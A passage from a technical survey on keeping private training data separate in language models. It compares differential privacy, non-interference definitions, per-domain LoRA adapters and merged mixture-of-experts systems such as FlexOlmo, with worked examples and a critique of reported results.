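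Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, obtain such a bound by voting. Their method, PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), divides the data among many models called teachers, with no overlap. For each query, the system counts the votes nⱼ for each label j, adds random noise to every count, and announces only the winner:

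label = the j with the largest nⱼ + Lap(1/γ).

Lap(1/γ) is a random number from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, with a typical size of 1/γ. Papernot and colleagues used 250 teachers and γ = 0.05, so the noise was typically around 20 votes.

Suppose 200 teachers read a handwritten digit as 3, 40 read it as 5 and 10 read it as 8. If the noise for these labels is −31, +18 and −6, the noisy counts are 169, 58 and 4, and 3 wins unless another digit gets an extraordinary amount of noise. Papernot and colleagues bound the probability that the leading label loses by adding up, for every other label,

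(2 + γ · gap) / (4 · e^(γ · gap)),

where gap is its distance in votes from the leader. The gap is 160 for label 5, 190 for label 8 and 200 for each of the seven remaining digits. The terms add up to 0.0020, so 3 loses at most 0.2% of the time.

Changing one training record affects only one teacher, so in the worst case one vote moves from label 3 to label 5. The counts become 199, 41 and 10, and the bound rises only to 0.0021. In a close vote, the outcome depends more on the noise. With two possible labels and a count of 126 to 124, one changed vote produces a tie, and the leader's chance of winning falls from 52.5% to 50%.

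Moving one vote changes two counts by one each, and each change can alter the probabilities by a factor of at most e^γ. Every answer therefore satisfies differential privacy with ε = 2γ = 0.1. (In describing their experiments, Papernot and colleagues give 0.05, which does not match their theorem.) The privacy losses add up over repeated answers, so PATE uses a limited number of the teachers' answers to label public data, trains a new model called the student on that data, and releases only the student. Users can then query the student as often as they like, or even inspect its weights, with no further loss of privacy.

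For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the student used 100 labels and reached 98.00% accuracy, compared with 99.18% for a model trained without privacy. The total privacy budget was ε = 2.04 with δ = 10⁻⁵. For the house numbers, the student used 1,000 labels and reached 90.66% accuracy, compared with 92.80% without privacy, at ε = 8.19 with δ = 10⁻⁶. The MNIST bound is fairly strong, but the house-number bound gives weak protection in the worst case, since e^8.19 is about 3,600.

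Adding up 0.1 per label would have given budgets of 10 and 100. Papernot and colleagues got lower totals partly by counting less for labels on which the teachers largely agree, since a single record can then hardly change the result. Budgets calculated this way depend on the private data and can reveal a little about it. Papernot and colleagues describe how to add noise to the budget before publishing it, but they did not do this for the figures they report.

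### Protecting a whole domain

The company with the code assistant has to protect whole repositories. If δ is zero, a bound of ε for one record becomes kε for k records, because we apply the inequality once for each record that changes. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 1 for ten records and 10 for a hundred. A bound of 10 allows a probability to change by a factor of about 22,000.

The domains in Tiwari and colleagues' Reddit data hold between 3,000 and 900,000 samples. Guaranteeing ε = 1 for even the smallest domain would require ε = 0.00033 per sample. They cite studies in which fine-tuning GPT-2 privately reduced accuracy by 1% to 40%, even though it protected only single samples at ε = 8, and they expect far greater losses when protecting whole domains. In *DOMBA*, Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2024) likewise object that private training assumes a secret occurs in only a few records, whereas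 a department's secrets may appear throughout its documents.

PATE could avoid this multiplication by giving each repository its own teacher. Its proof allows the affected teacher to change in any way, so the bound of 0.1 per answer would cover the whole repository. But a fact found in only one repository would get one vote out of 250 and almost always lose, even when the engineer asking has permission to read it. More generally, Tiwari and colleagues point out that differential privacy limits what all users can gain from all the protected data, while an access policy should let each user benefit fully from the part they are allowed to read.

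They consider differential privacy a better fit for a service with millions of users, where each user's data is a separate domain. Training and storing an adapter for every user could be prohibitively expensive. Bounding each person's influence reduces accuracy less when there are so many users, because the model can learn what their data have in common without relying much on any one person's data.

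### Allowing a small leak between domains

Tiwari and colleagues also propose a definition between exact non-interference and differential privacy. Write P_D(O | a, x) for the probability that a model trained on D gives an output in the set O to a user with access policy a and query x. The model satisfies ε-non-interference for a if, for all datasets D and D′, every query and every set of outputs,

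dⱼ = d′ⱼ for every j in a  ⇒  e^(−ε) ≤ P_D(O | a, x) / P_D′(O | a, x) ≤ e^ε.

Setting ε to 0 gives the exact condition. The accessible domains can affect the output without limit, but changing all the closed domains at once can change the probabilities by at most the permitted factor.

Tiwari and colleagues describe PATE's comparison as a special case in which the user lacks access to exactly one domain. If PATE had one teacher per repository, its bound of 0.1 per answer would hold for any single inaccessible repository. For an engineer without access to 15 repositories, the bound would be 1.5 per answer.

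They say the same of SubMix, which Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) designed for text in *Submix*. SubMix is a form of private prediction, which means it protects the answers a service gives out but not the weights, which stay on the server. It divides users' data into parts, splits each part in half, and fine-tunes one language model on each half. If the two models for a part predict similar next tokens, they have probably learned something general. If they disagree, one of them may have memorized something, and the system relies more on a public model. After each token, SubMix calculates how much the probabilities would have changed without each part and deducts that amount from the part's budget. Once any part's budget runs out, only the public model answers.

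On Wikipedia text, the public GPT-2 had a perplexity of 37.5, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 20.0. SubMix reached 26.9 with ε = 2 over 1,024 tokens, which is less than two pages of text. It needed about eight times the computation of a single model. Its ε limits the Rényi divergence, a kind of average difference between two sets of probabilities, so it does not cap every ratio between them as ε-non-interference does.

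Tiwari and colleagues expect a small leak to help most with queries that fall outside a user's own domains. For example, an engineer who may read only repository A might ask for invoice code that exists only in B. Since D′ may leave B empty, the answer can differ only by a limited amount from what a model without B would give. If that model gives the token "ledger" a probability of 0.2, B can raise it to at most 0.22 with ε = 0.1, or 0.54 with ε = 1.

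Limiting the leak therefore also limits the benefit. If ε applies to a whole answer of T tokens, closed domains can lower its perplexity by a factor of at most e^(ε/T). With ε = 1 and 100 tokens, the improvement is at most 1%. Applying ε = 0.1 to each token separately would allow almost 10%, but the bound for the whole answer would then be 10. Further questions would add to that bound, whereas exact non-interference does not weaken as more questions are asked.

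SubMix gained far more from a small ε because it compares the full ensemble with one that lacks a single part, so anything that several parts have in common remains in both. An engineer without access to many repositories does not get this benefit under ε-non-interference, because the definition also protects what those repositories have in common.

### Later systems

Tiwari and colleagues left the design of a mechanism to future work. Research on private prediction has continued, mostly with other aims. *DP-Fusion* (2025) protects marked groups of words in a prompt while a model paraphrases the document. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) uses private prediction to write synthetic text. It notes the drawback that every generated token adds to the privacy loss, whereas private fine-tuning adds to it only during training.

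Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, lessen this drawback. They train 128 LoRA adapters on overlapping subsets of a corpus, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and secretly pick one subset as the real one. All 128 adapters vote on each token, and the system adds noise in proportion to their disagreement. When they all agree, it adds none, because the token reveals nothing about which subset is real. The system kept 74% of the accuracy gained by fine-tuning, and a membership inference attack could succeed at most 51.08% of the time after a million tokens, compared with 50% for guessing.

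In Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's comparison, PMixED, an earlier method that mixes each private model with a public one, lost nearly all its benefit over a million tokens. However, PMixED gives a worst-case guarantee, while their bound is an average over the random choice of subset.

One of their tests shows why this kind of privacy is not enough for access control. They forced the 64 adapters whose subsets contained a planted string to reproduce it. With enough noise, the string appeared in the output about half the time, whether or not the real subset contained it. An attacker could not tell whether the string was in the real subset, but could still read it. Exact non-interference would prevent this if the string came only from closed domains.

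DOMBA comes closer to the code assistant's problem. Segal and colleagues divide the access levels into two groups and train a model on each. Each model scores a token by its probability relative to that model's typical token. They combine the scores with an average that stays close to the smaller value, so a token scores high only if both models score it high. Suppose one model has learned a secret and scores a token at 100, while the other scores it at 1. The ordinary average is 50.5, but the harmonic mean, one of the averages they consider, is about 2. To serve a particular access level, they take the model that was not trained on that level's documents and fine-tune it on them, so that both models have learned them.

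Segal and colleagues prove a limit on how much more probability the combined model gives any token than either model does alone. The limit depends on how much the two models differ on the given text, so the company can't set it in advance as it could set ε. A secret that appears in both groups has no protection.

Work on copyright uses a similar construction. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) trains two models on separate halves of the data, so that each work is missing from one model's training data, and keeps the final model close to both. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet this standard and still enable verbatim copying, and notes that the standard guarantees nothing over many prompts. Access control has the same gap if the system limits what each answer can reveal but doesn't track the total across answers.

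None of these systems satisfies ε-non-interference for a chosen set of closed domains with an ε fixed in advance. A simple mechanism that would do so follows from the definition, but these papers do not test it. The system computes one set of token probabilities from the accessible experts and another from all the experts. It then mixes as much of the second set into the first as it can while keeping every probability within a factor of e^(ε/2) of its value in the first set. The first set is the same for D and D′, so each token's mixed probabilities under D and D′ differ by a factor of at most e^ε.

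Suppose ε = 0.2, and the accessible experts give "ledger" a probability of 0.2 while all the experts together give it 0.6. The mixture may then give it at most 0.221, so the full set of experts gets a weight of only about 5%. With a weight that small, a company may prefer to grant an engineer access to one more repository. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) allows no such mixing and aims to ensure that private experts never run for an unauthorised request.

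## Experiments with one adapter per security domain

Training one adapter per domain can satisfy exact non-interference without adding noise, but it reduces accuracy somewhat because adapters trained separately can't learn from each other's data and may work badly when combined. Tiwari and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy on Reddit comments and open-source code. Later systems apply the idea to larger models and use other methods to choose and combine the adapters, some of which break non-interference.

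### Accuracy under random access policies

The Reddit data covers a year of comments from 50 forums, with about 19,000 tokens in the smallest and 500 million in the largest. The code comes from 79 GitHub repositories in five programming languages. Tiwari and colleagues used GPT-2 for the forums and OPT, a language model from Meta, for the code, and trained one adapter per forum or repository. They also fine-tuned a full copy of the model for each of the five largest forums, which was at most 0.1% better than an adapter.

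They then drew 500 random access policies for the forums and 790 for the repositories, covering every possible number of accessible domains. For each policy, they measured perplexity on test text from all the domains, including the inaccessible ones. They compared the results with those of the base model, trained only on public data, and an insecure model fine-tuned on every domain at once.

Access to one forum lowered perplexity by an average of 11.5% relative to the base model. Access to all 50 lowered it by about 38%, compared with 48% for the insecure model. On code, access to all the repositories lowered perplexity by 44% to 62%, depending on the programming language, compared with about 75% for the insecure model.

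Even for a user who is allowed to read everything, separately trained adapters therefore give higher perplexity than the insecure model. If the base model has a perplexity of 10, these figures correspond to 6.2 for the separate forum adapters and 5.2 for the insecure model. The gap is much larger on code, where the corresponding values are 3.8 to 5.6 for the adapters and 2.5 for the insecure model.

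The 11.5% improvement looks small mainly because 49 of the 50 forums in the test were closed to the user. To check whether the design was the cause, Tiwari and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each of 50 of the policies, on exactly the data that the policy allowed. These models also did worse when fewer domains were accessible, so much of the loss comes from the access rule itself. Engineers mostly work on repositories they can open, so random policies probably understate how much an engineer with few permissions would gain.

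In another test, Tiwari and colleagues removed access to the domain that the test text came from. When many other domains were accessible, the largest improvement was only 8% lower on Reddit text and 4% lower on Python code than with the matching domain accessible. An engineer could therefore get useful help with a repository that has no adapter yet. The result also shows that these repositories have much in common, but one can't tell from perplexity whether they share a programming style or contain copied functions.

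With all 50 forums accessible, using only the few most relevant adapters gave the best results, weighting all the adapters by relevance came second, and averaging them equally did worst. Averaging the adapters' output probabilities lowered perplexity by up to 38%, while merging their parameters into one adapter lowered it by only 29%.

### Running costs and limits of the test

Tiwari and colleagues timed a larger version of GPT-2 with 10,000 domains and three active experts. Generating 500 tokens took 10.6 seconds, compared with 10.4 for the ordinary model. This 1.9% increase was the largest they found, and memory use per GPU rose by at most 13%. However, the three experts ran in parallel on three GPUs, so together they needed about 3.4 times as much memory and about three times as much computation as one ordinary model.

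The timings are averages over 1,000 generated tokens, which hides most of the delay before the first one. Choosing among 10,000 domains took 0.16 seconds, about as long as generating one token, so an engineer would wait roughly twice as long for the first token of a suggestion. With 100 domains, the choice took 0.006 seconds.

The accuracy and timing tests also chose experts differently when the user did not name the domain. The accuracy tests used a sample of 10,000 tokens, far longer than most prompts, while the timing tests used 100. Many forums could be identified from 128 tokens, but a few needed as many as 8,000. The published accuracy and speed may therefore not be possible together unless the user names the domain.

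GPT-2 and OPT are small, old models, so the percentages may not carry over to current ones. A stronger base model already predicts ordinary code well and may gain less from an adapter, although it may also learn more from the same private data. Tiwari and colleagues simulated the domains using the largest suitable public repositories, whereas a company may have many small ones, with permissions that follow teams and projects. Perplexity also does not measure whether suggested code runs.

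### Choosing among adapters for larger models

Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *AdapterSwap*, worked with four models of about seven billion parameters. They divided a collection of web pages by site, treated each of 21 sites as a security domain, and trained one LoRA adapter per site. Their system chooses an adapter in four steps:

1. A public model turns sample texts from every site into vectors of 768 numbers.
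2. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) compresses the vectors, keeping the directions that best separate the sites.
3. A Gaussian mixture model describes the compressed vectors as a set of bell-shaped clusters, one per adapter.
4. The system ranks the adapters by how well their clusters match the query, and excludes those the user may not use.

Each adapter learns from only one site, so the design meets the parameter isolation condition. It does not meet the secure routing condition, because it excludes closed adapters only in the last step, after data from closed sites has helped determine the compression and the clusters.

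A small example, which is not from the paper, shows how a repository that an engineer may not read can change which adapter the system picks. Suppose the texts of each repository form a small, round cloud of points in two dimensions, all of the same size, and LDA compresses them to one dimension. A's centre is at (0, 0) and C's is at (2, 2). An engineer who may read A and C but not B sends a query at (0.5, 1.5). If B's centre is at (4, 0), the three centres differ most in the horizontal direction, so LDA keeps only the horizontal coordinate. The query's coordinate is then 0.5, which is closer to A's 0 than to C's 2, so the system picks A's adapter. If B's centre is at (0, 4) instead, LDA keeps the vertical coordinate, 1.5, and the system picks C's adapter.

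As with gate-cluster, the company can fix this by fitting the LDA and the clusters separately for each policy. Fleshman and colleagues note that refitting both takes little compute.

They tested the adapters by giving each model the first half of a document and measuring its perplexity on the second half:

| Model | Correct adapter | Adapter ranked first | Top two combined | Top three combined | Ranked first, correct adapter blocked |
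|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 2.9 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.7 | 3.1 | 588 | 1,456 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8 | 2.4 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.4 | 1.9 | 34.8 | 43.0 | 28.2 |

Blocking the correct adapter raised perplexity sharply, as it should. But the documents came from the adapters' own training data, so the low perplexity with the correct adapter shows how well the adapters memorized those documents and is only weak evidence of how they would perform on new text. The comparison also leaves out the base model without any adapter, so some of the increase may come from using an unsuitable adapter, which can be worse than using none.

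Deleting documents required retraining only the affected adapter, which took as little as one-eightieth of the computation needed to fine-tune on the whole collection. Perplexity on the deleted documents rose from 1.4–2.9 to 11.9–25.8.

### Permission filters, hints and keys

The corporate chatbot in *AC-LoRA* needs no trained router, and on two datasets it matched or exceeded leading methods for mixing LoRA adapters. According to a summary on the website Paper Notes, the system first removes all documents the user may not read, then finds the remaining ones most similar to the query. It averages these documents' similarity scores for each adapter and drops adapters with low averages. It then converts the averages into weights with the softmax function and uses them to blend the adapters' corrections inside the model.

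This procedure meets all three conditions because each adapter learns from one dataset and every score and weight is computed from the query and accessible documents. As in Tiwari and colleagues' routing, the system has to remove inaccessible items before it ranks the rest.

The same summary describes a feature that breaks the guarantee. The system also searches all the documents, and if the best match is one the user isn't allowed to read, it displays a hint that more relevant information may exist. Each hint reveals something about the restricted documents, so an engineer could ask about one possible secret project after another and watch for the hint. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to about a million possibilities. A company that wants this feature could base the hints on short descriptions that it is willing to show everyone.

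*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) controls access with a secret key instead of a list of permissions. The key is a single special token at the start of the prompt. A small trained network reads the model's internal vector at that position and picks one adapter. The vector depends only on the key and the start-of-text marker before it, so nothing later in the prompt can change the choice. The network picked the right adapter every time in the paper's evaluations, and the extra step added less than 4% to the response time.

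However, both adapters learn from the same records. One is trained on the raw text, such as emails and court cases. The other is trained on a protected version, for example with names and addresses masked, and answers users who have no valid key. The private records still influence those answers, so the system does not satisfy non-interference for the records as a whole. Masking can satisfy it for the masked words alone, because changing them does not change the masked text or the second adapter. Personal details that the masking software misses do not have this protection.

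The routing passes the test, since Shaaban and Elmahallawy trained the network on synthetic prompts. But a neural network is an odd way to check a key, because an ordinary program could compare the key with a stored list and make no mistakes.

### Two measures of access control

Jayaraman and colleagues had the surrounding system choose adapters using only the user's permissions, not the query. No training data can influence this choice, so it meets the condition of secure routing. They tested the design on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with five datasets, divided into three to ten domains. For the audit described earlier, they proposed two measures of how much the choice of adapter matters.

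The utility gap index measures how much worse the answers get with the wrong adapter. If A's adapter completes 55% of the functions in repository A correctly and C's adapter completes 5% of them, the gap is 0.50. The index averages the absolute gap over all pairs of domains or sets of domains that do not overlap.

The domain distinguishability index uses membership inference. With A's adapter active, the auditor gives every text a score for how likely it is to be training data. The simplest attack gives higher scores to texts that the model predicts better. The auditor compares the scores of texts from A's training data with those of texts from C's. A common version of the index is the AUC, the probability that a random text from A scores higher than a random text from C. Suppose two texts from A score 0.9 and 0.6, and two from C score 0.7 and 0.2. The text from A scores higher in three of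 the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

With one active domain, the average AUC was between 0.93 and 1.00 on four of the five datasets, depending on the attack. The fifth, PubMedQA, consists of medical articles that Jayaraman and colleagues sorted into ten groups by similarity. Its utility gap was close to zero because the groups were so similar to each other, but an attack that compared the loss on each text with the base model's loss still reached an AUC of 1.00. Distinguishability can therefore show that the right adapter is active even when answer quality does not.

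For comparison, Jayaraman and colleagues trained a single adapter on all the domains and added an instruction such as "use domain 1" to each prompt. The average AUC was between 0.50 and 0.59 and the utility gap was close to zero, so the instruction had little effect on the model's behavior. If a model behaves the same whichever domain the prompt names, the AUC for A against C and the AUC for C against A add up to 1, so the average is 0.5 even when some texts are easier to predict than others.

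High scores on both measures are good evidence that a system loads different adapters for different users. They do not prove non-interference, since such audits can miss slight leaks. Low scores do not prove a leak either, because an adapter that learned nothing would score 0.5 for distinguishability and 0 for the utility gap without leaking any closed data.

Jayaraman and colleagues designed the distinguishability index so that higher values mean stronger enforcement. *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha et al., 2026) instead reports values between about 0.61 and 0.65 and concludes, because these are above chance, that combining adapters does not give strong privacy. On Jayaraman and colleagues' scale, 0.61 is a poor result because the adapters are hard to tell apart. Their own merged adapters for two domains reached 0.92 on the same dataset, with the same base model and type of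 attack.

A high distinguishability index could matter to someone who wants to hide which texts an adapter trained on, but under access control, a user whose adapter is active is allowed to read those texts. A better test for leaks would switch off B's adapter and check whether an attacker can tell B's training files from similar files left out of training. If the isolation works, the attacker should do no better than chance. The index does not measure this, so values of 0.61 to 0.65 are not evidence that closed data leaked.

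### Combining several domains

The engineer in the running example can read several repositories, and this is where the adapter systems do worst. Jayaraman and colleagues compared three methods:

- **Activate** runs all the permitted adapters and averages their corrections at each layer.
- **Merge** combines the parameters of the permitted adapters into one adapter in advance.
- **Union** is the design described earlier, with a new adapter for each combination of domains in use.

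Activate and Merge meet the three conditions because they use only separately trained adapters from accessible domains. Union does not isolate parameters by domain, but it still satisfies non-interference, as does any design with one model per access policy.

Union gave the best results. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in ten subject areas, Llama's utility gap in exact answers with two active domains was 0.59 for Union, 0.20 for Activate and 0.18 for Merge. With more than two domains, Merge did better than Activate, but Merge's gap kept shrinking while Union's stayed high.

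Jayaraman and colleagues attribute the losses to interference between adapters. Dilution may also contribute, because an equal average of n LoRA adapters gives the correction (1/n) · Σ BⱼAⱼ. With five adapters, each adapter's correction has a fifth of its usual strength. Tiwari and colleagues' output averaging can avoid this because its weights need not be equal.

The results from AdapterSwap are harder to explain by dilution. The top two adapters included the correct one for 82% to 88% of documents, yet combining them gave higher perplexity in three of the four models than blocking the correct adapter altogether. Fleshman and colleagues call the results reasonable for every model except Gemma, which seems generous given how much better a single adapter did. They also found that adapters must start from the same random values if they are to be mixed. One possible cause of the failure is averaging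 the two LoRA matrices separately. For two adapters this gives

¼ · (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = ¼ · (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

The last two terms combine halves of different adapters that never trained together. Adding the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ directly avoids these terms.

Separate adapters can also do worse on new questions even when only one is active. On SimpleQA questions outside the training data, Llama answered 2% exactly right with separate adapters and 17% with a single adapter trained on all ten subjects. The separate adapters got 55% of their training questions right, so the large utility gaps on this dataset come from memorized answers. Each adapter had only about 400 training questions. On a much larger set of news articles with four domains, separate and joint training did about equally well on new text, at 18% and 17%. Jayaraman and colleagues expect separate adapters to improve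 with more data. These two results fit that expectation, but the researchers ran each setting only once.

Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues tested whether interference depends on the directions of the adapters' corrections. Corrections are orthogonal if their cosine similarity is zero, and a common hypothesis is that orthogonal corrections interfere less. One of their merging methods averages the corrections directly. The other scales them to equal length before averaging and then restores a length. The two methods gave almost identical results, although the second should have worked better if overlapping directions were the main problem. Neither cosine similarity nor orthogonality predicted how well the merged adapters performed.

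This is weak evidence against the hypothesis. With the merged adapters, Llama answered only about 0.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly and Mistral about 1.2%, so even a useful difference between the methods would be hard to detect. The paper also reports a gain of 0.1178 on SimpleQA from adding a domain's adapter, but its table gives 0.0114 for Llama and 0.0149 for Mistral. The design also has a weakness for access control, because every user gets a shared baseline adapter underneath the domain adapters, and this baseline, like the base model, must be free of restricted data.

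## Experiments with independently trained experts merged into one model

Separately trained adapters often work badly together, partly because their training doesn't prepare them to be combined. Some researchers instead train a much larger module, a full set of feed-forward layers, on each body of data and merge these experts into a single mixture-of-experts model. The most developed example is FlexOlmo, in which each data owner trains its own expert alongside a frozen public model.

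### From DEMix to Branch-Train-MiX

In *DEMix Layers* (2021), Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues replaced every feed-forward layer of a Transformer with eight experts, one for each kind of text in the training data, such as court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments. Each training document had a label that determined which expert it trained, so there was no router to train. After 48 hours of training, the smallest DEMix model had an average perplexity of 17.8, compared with 20.6 for an ordinary model. At the largest size, with 1.3 billion parameters per GPU, the DEMix model reached 13.4 and the ordinary model 13.8. An ordinary model that received the label as an extra token also reached 13.4 at that size.

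Developers can delete a DEMix expert without further training, and Gururangan and colleagues suggest doing so to restrict unwanted material such as hate speech. But the attention layers and all other shared weights were trained on all eight kinds of text, so they keep some influence from the deleted expert's data. Gururangan and colleagues call the domains only partially disentangled.

Branch-Train-Merge (2022) copies an entire trained model several times and trains each copy on different text, so it has no jointly trained weights. For each prompt, the system averages the predictions of the copies that fit it best. According to *MixtureKit* (2025), developers can also merge all the copies into one model, which takes less computation to run.

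The separate copies satisfy parameter isolation, but the choice among them can still leak information. *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) includes a version that compares the words in the prompt with those in each copy's training data and gives rare words more weight. If a company measured rarity by counting words across all its repositories, closed code would affect which copies the system picks. Counting words only in public text would avoid this.

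Another objection to Branch-Train-Merge, from Sukhbaatar and colleagues, is that it leaves developers without a single model that they can fine-tune further, for example to follow instructions. Their method, Branch-Train-MiX, starts the same way. They trained three copies of Meta's language model Llama-2 7B, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. The mathematics copy improved from 14.7% to 39.5% on school mathematics problems but fell from 58.5% to 37.1% on trivia questions, because training on one subject had overwritten some of its other knowledge.

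To combine the strengths of the three copies, Sukhbaatar and colleagues placed the copies' feed-forward layers side by side as experts, with the original model's as a fourth. They averaged the attention layers and the remaining weights, added a router, and trained the merged model on another 80 billion tokens drawn from all the sources. This training is necessary because the router is untrained at first, the averaged attention layers probably don't suit any of the experts exactly, and the parts have never been used together. The finished model did better than Branch-Train-Merge on every task.

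Owners who can't pool their data can't use the method as designed, because it includes a joint training stage. That stage also ends the isolation, because the shared weights and the experts all learn from every source. Shi and colleagues, who developed FlexOlmo, tried the method without pooled data by merging four experts and running the joint stage on public text only. The merged model averaged 40.0 across 24 tasks, a little above the public model's 36.9 and below Branch-Train-Merge's 43.4.

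### How FlexOlmo trains experts separately

FlexOlmo moves the work of coordination into each owner's own training:

1. A developer trains an ordinary model on public data and gives every owner a copy.
2. Each owner turns its copy into a small mixture of experts by duplicating every feed-forward layer. One duplicate is the public expert and the other is the owner's expert.
3. The owner freezes the public expert, the attention layers and the other inherited weights, and trains only its own expert and the router entry that belongs to it.
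4. The developer collects the trained experts and router entries and places them beside the public expert in one model.

The router holds a vector rᵢ for each expert and scores a token's vector x by the dot product rᵢ · x. The highest-scoring experts then process the token, as in an ordinary mixture of experts. However, each owner prepares its own vector instead of training it jointly with the others. The owner runs a sample of its documents through a public embedding model, which turns each document into a vector, and sets rᵢ initially to the average of these vectors. Shi and colleagues used 1,000 documents per dataset. The owner then adjusts rᵢ while training its expert. To merge the routers, the developer only has to stack the vectors.

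This works because every owner trains with the same frozen parts. No owner changes the attention layers, so the experts all learn to process the same kind of internal vector. The public expert's router vector, r_pub, is also frozen, so every owner measures its scores against the same standard. If each owner adjusted its own copy of r_pub, a score of 2 from one owner might mean something different from a score of 2 from another.

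An owner's expert competes only with the public expert during training, so it can win too much text. A mathematics expert that never trained on computer code might outscore the code expert on it. FlexOlmo therefore adds a negative bias bᵢ to each contributed expert's score, and the expert beats the public one only if

rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_pub · x.

Suppose the public expert scores 1.0 on both a word from a news story and part of an equation, while the mathematics expert scores 1.3 on the word and 2.1 on the equation. Without a bias, the mathematics expert scores higher on both. A bias of −0.5 lowers its scores to 0.8 and 1.6, so it scores higher only on the equation. The bias is meant to confine each expert to the text most typical of its own data and leave the rest to other experts.

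Shi and colleagues tested these components on a smaller model with four experts, for public text, mathematics, educational text and code. This model averaged 46.7 across the 24 tasks before optional router tuning. Removing the bias lowered the average to 45.8, and also starting the router vectors from random values lowered it to 44.4. Without coordinated training, the average was 38.8. Most of that loss was in mathematics, where the score fell from 51.5 to 19.3. The mathematics expert scored 50.4 by itself, so the merged model was not making good use of knowledge the expert still had.

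Routing in FlexOlmo also depends on having a good, publicly available embedding model. When Shi and colleagues computed the starting vectors with the public model instead of a dedicated embedding model, the average score fell from 46.7 to 43.5, and the score on code fell from 18.2 to 8.7.

### Results with seven closed datasets

The full FlexOlmo starts from a public 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Shi and colleagues added experts for seven datasets that stood in for closed ones: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens. The merged model has 37 billion parameters and uses four of its eight experts for each token.

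The evaluation covered 31 tasks. The table gives the overall averages and some of the individual scores. The Branch-Train-Merge column shows the version with two active models, which was the strongest earlier merging method in the comparison.

| Tasks | Public model | Branch-Train-Merge | FlexOlmo, router not tuned | FlexOlmo, router tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 68.7 | 68.7 | 69.2 | 70.8 |
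| Five question-answering tests | 58.8 | 57.7 | 53.2 | 59.8 |
| Difficult reasoning problems | 35.7 | 44.3 | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 23.1 | 52.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 24.0 | 18.6 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 73.6 | 78.2 | 80.7 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 54.4 | 60.1 | 62.2 |
| Average of all categories | 42.4 | 47.6 | 51.3 | 52.4 |

The merged model also did better than any of its parts. The best of the seven experts averaged 41.8 by itself, slightly less than the public model, because each had lost general ability while specializing. Merging restored that ability and kept most of the specialist gains.

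The average score rose ten points over the public model's, from 42.4 to 52.4. That is a 24% improvement, although Shi and colleagues report 41%. About half of the rise came from mathematics and code, which the public model could barely do. The gain on ordinary multiple-choice and question-answering tests was only one or two points. An owner can therefore expect a new expert to help mainly with subjects that the public model handles badly.

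Shi and colleagues also trained a mixture of experts on all the data together to measure how much keeping the data apart reduces performance. In the four-expert comparison, this unrestricted model averaged 51.5 and FlexOlmo with a tuned router averaged 47.8. The two had equal data, but the unrestricted model used about twice as much computation in training. When the unrestricted model had the same computation as FlexOlmo but only half the data, it averaged 46.3, below FlexOlmo. With equal data, the gap was largest on code, where FlexOlmo scored 17.3 and the unrestricted model scored 27.0.

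FlexOlmo also needs more computation to run than its public model. With four experts active, each token passes through 20 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as in the public model. In a test with a stronger starting point, Shi and colleagues added mathematics and code experts to a model trained on 4 trillion tokens. The result averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary model that continued from the same starting point with equal training computation. But the version with experts needed 2.5 times as much computation per token.

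The closed datasets were simulations, and real data owners would face limits that the simulations did not impose. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite the Reddit posts as exam questions, but a hospital that can't share its records couldn't send them to OpenAI. The researchers also chose which Reddit forums to include using search queries adapted from the test questions of MMLU, one of the evaluation benchmarks. This could favour the model on MMLU, but the effect was probably small, since the Reddit expert alone scored 56.1 and the public model 55.9.

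### Withdrawing a dataset

Shi and colleagues tested withdrawal by removing the news expert. The model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. This is useful evidence that experts do not depend heavily on one another, but it reveals little about what the model still knows. In the news test, a model continues an article from its first 32 tokens, and another language model grades the continuation for journalistic quality, coherence and fluency. A model could do worse on this test and still know facts from the withdrawn articles. The public model scored 76.0 without a news expert, so it had learned to write passable news from other web text.

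Shi and colleagues state that removing a module guarantees the complete removal of its data, and *Breaking the Language Model Monolith* (Shi, 2026) describes the opt-out as exact and guaranteed. This is correct without router tuning, because each owner's expert, router vector and bias depend only on the public model, the embedding model and that owner's data. If the developer deletes one owner's expert, router vector and bias, the remaining parameters are the same as if that owner had never taken part.

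The untuned version therefore also meets the three conditions for non-interference, provided that the system drops closed experts before it picks the top four and that the public model and embedding model were never trained on closed data. The second requirement is hard to check because Shi and colleagues drew both the news dataset and the public text from the same web crawl and separated them with a classifier. Any news article that the classifier missed was used to train the public model, and removing the news expert does not undo that training.

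The optional router tuning, which produced the headline average of 52.4, weakens the guarantee. The paper does not discuss this, but it follows from the procedure. For each closed dataset, Shi and colleagues trained a small classifier on 250,000 closed and 250,000 public documents, and used it to find public documents that resemble the closed ones. After merging the experts, they tuned all the router vectors together on these documents and other public text, using 5 billion tokens in total.

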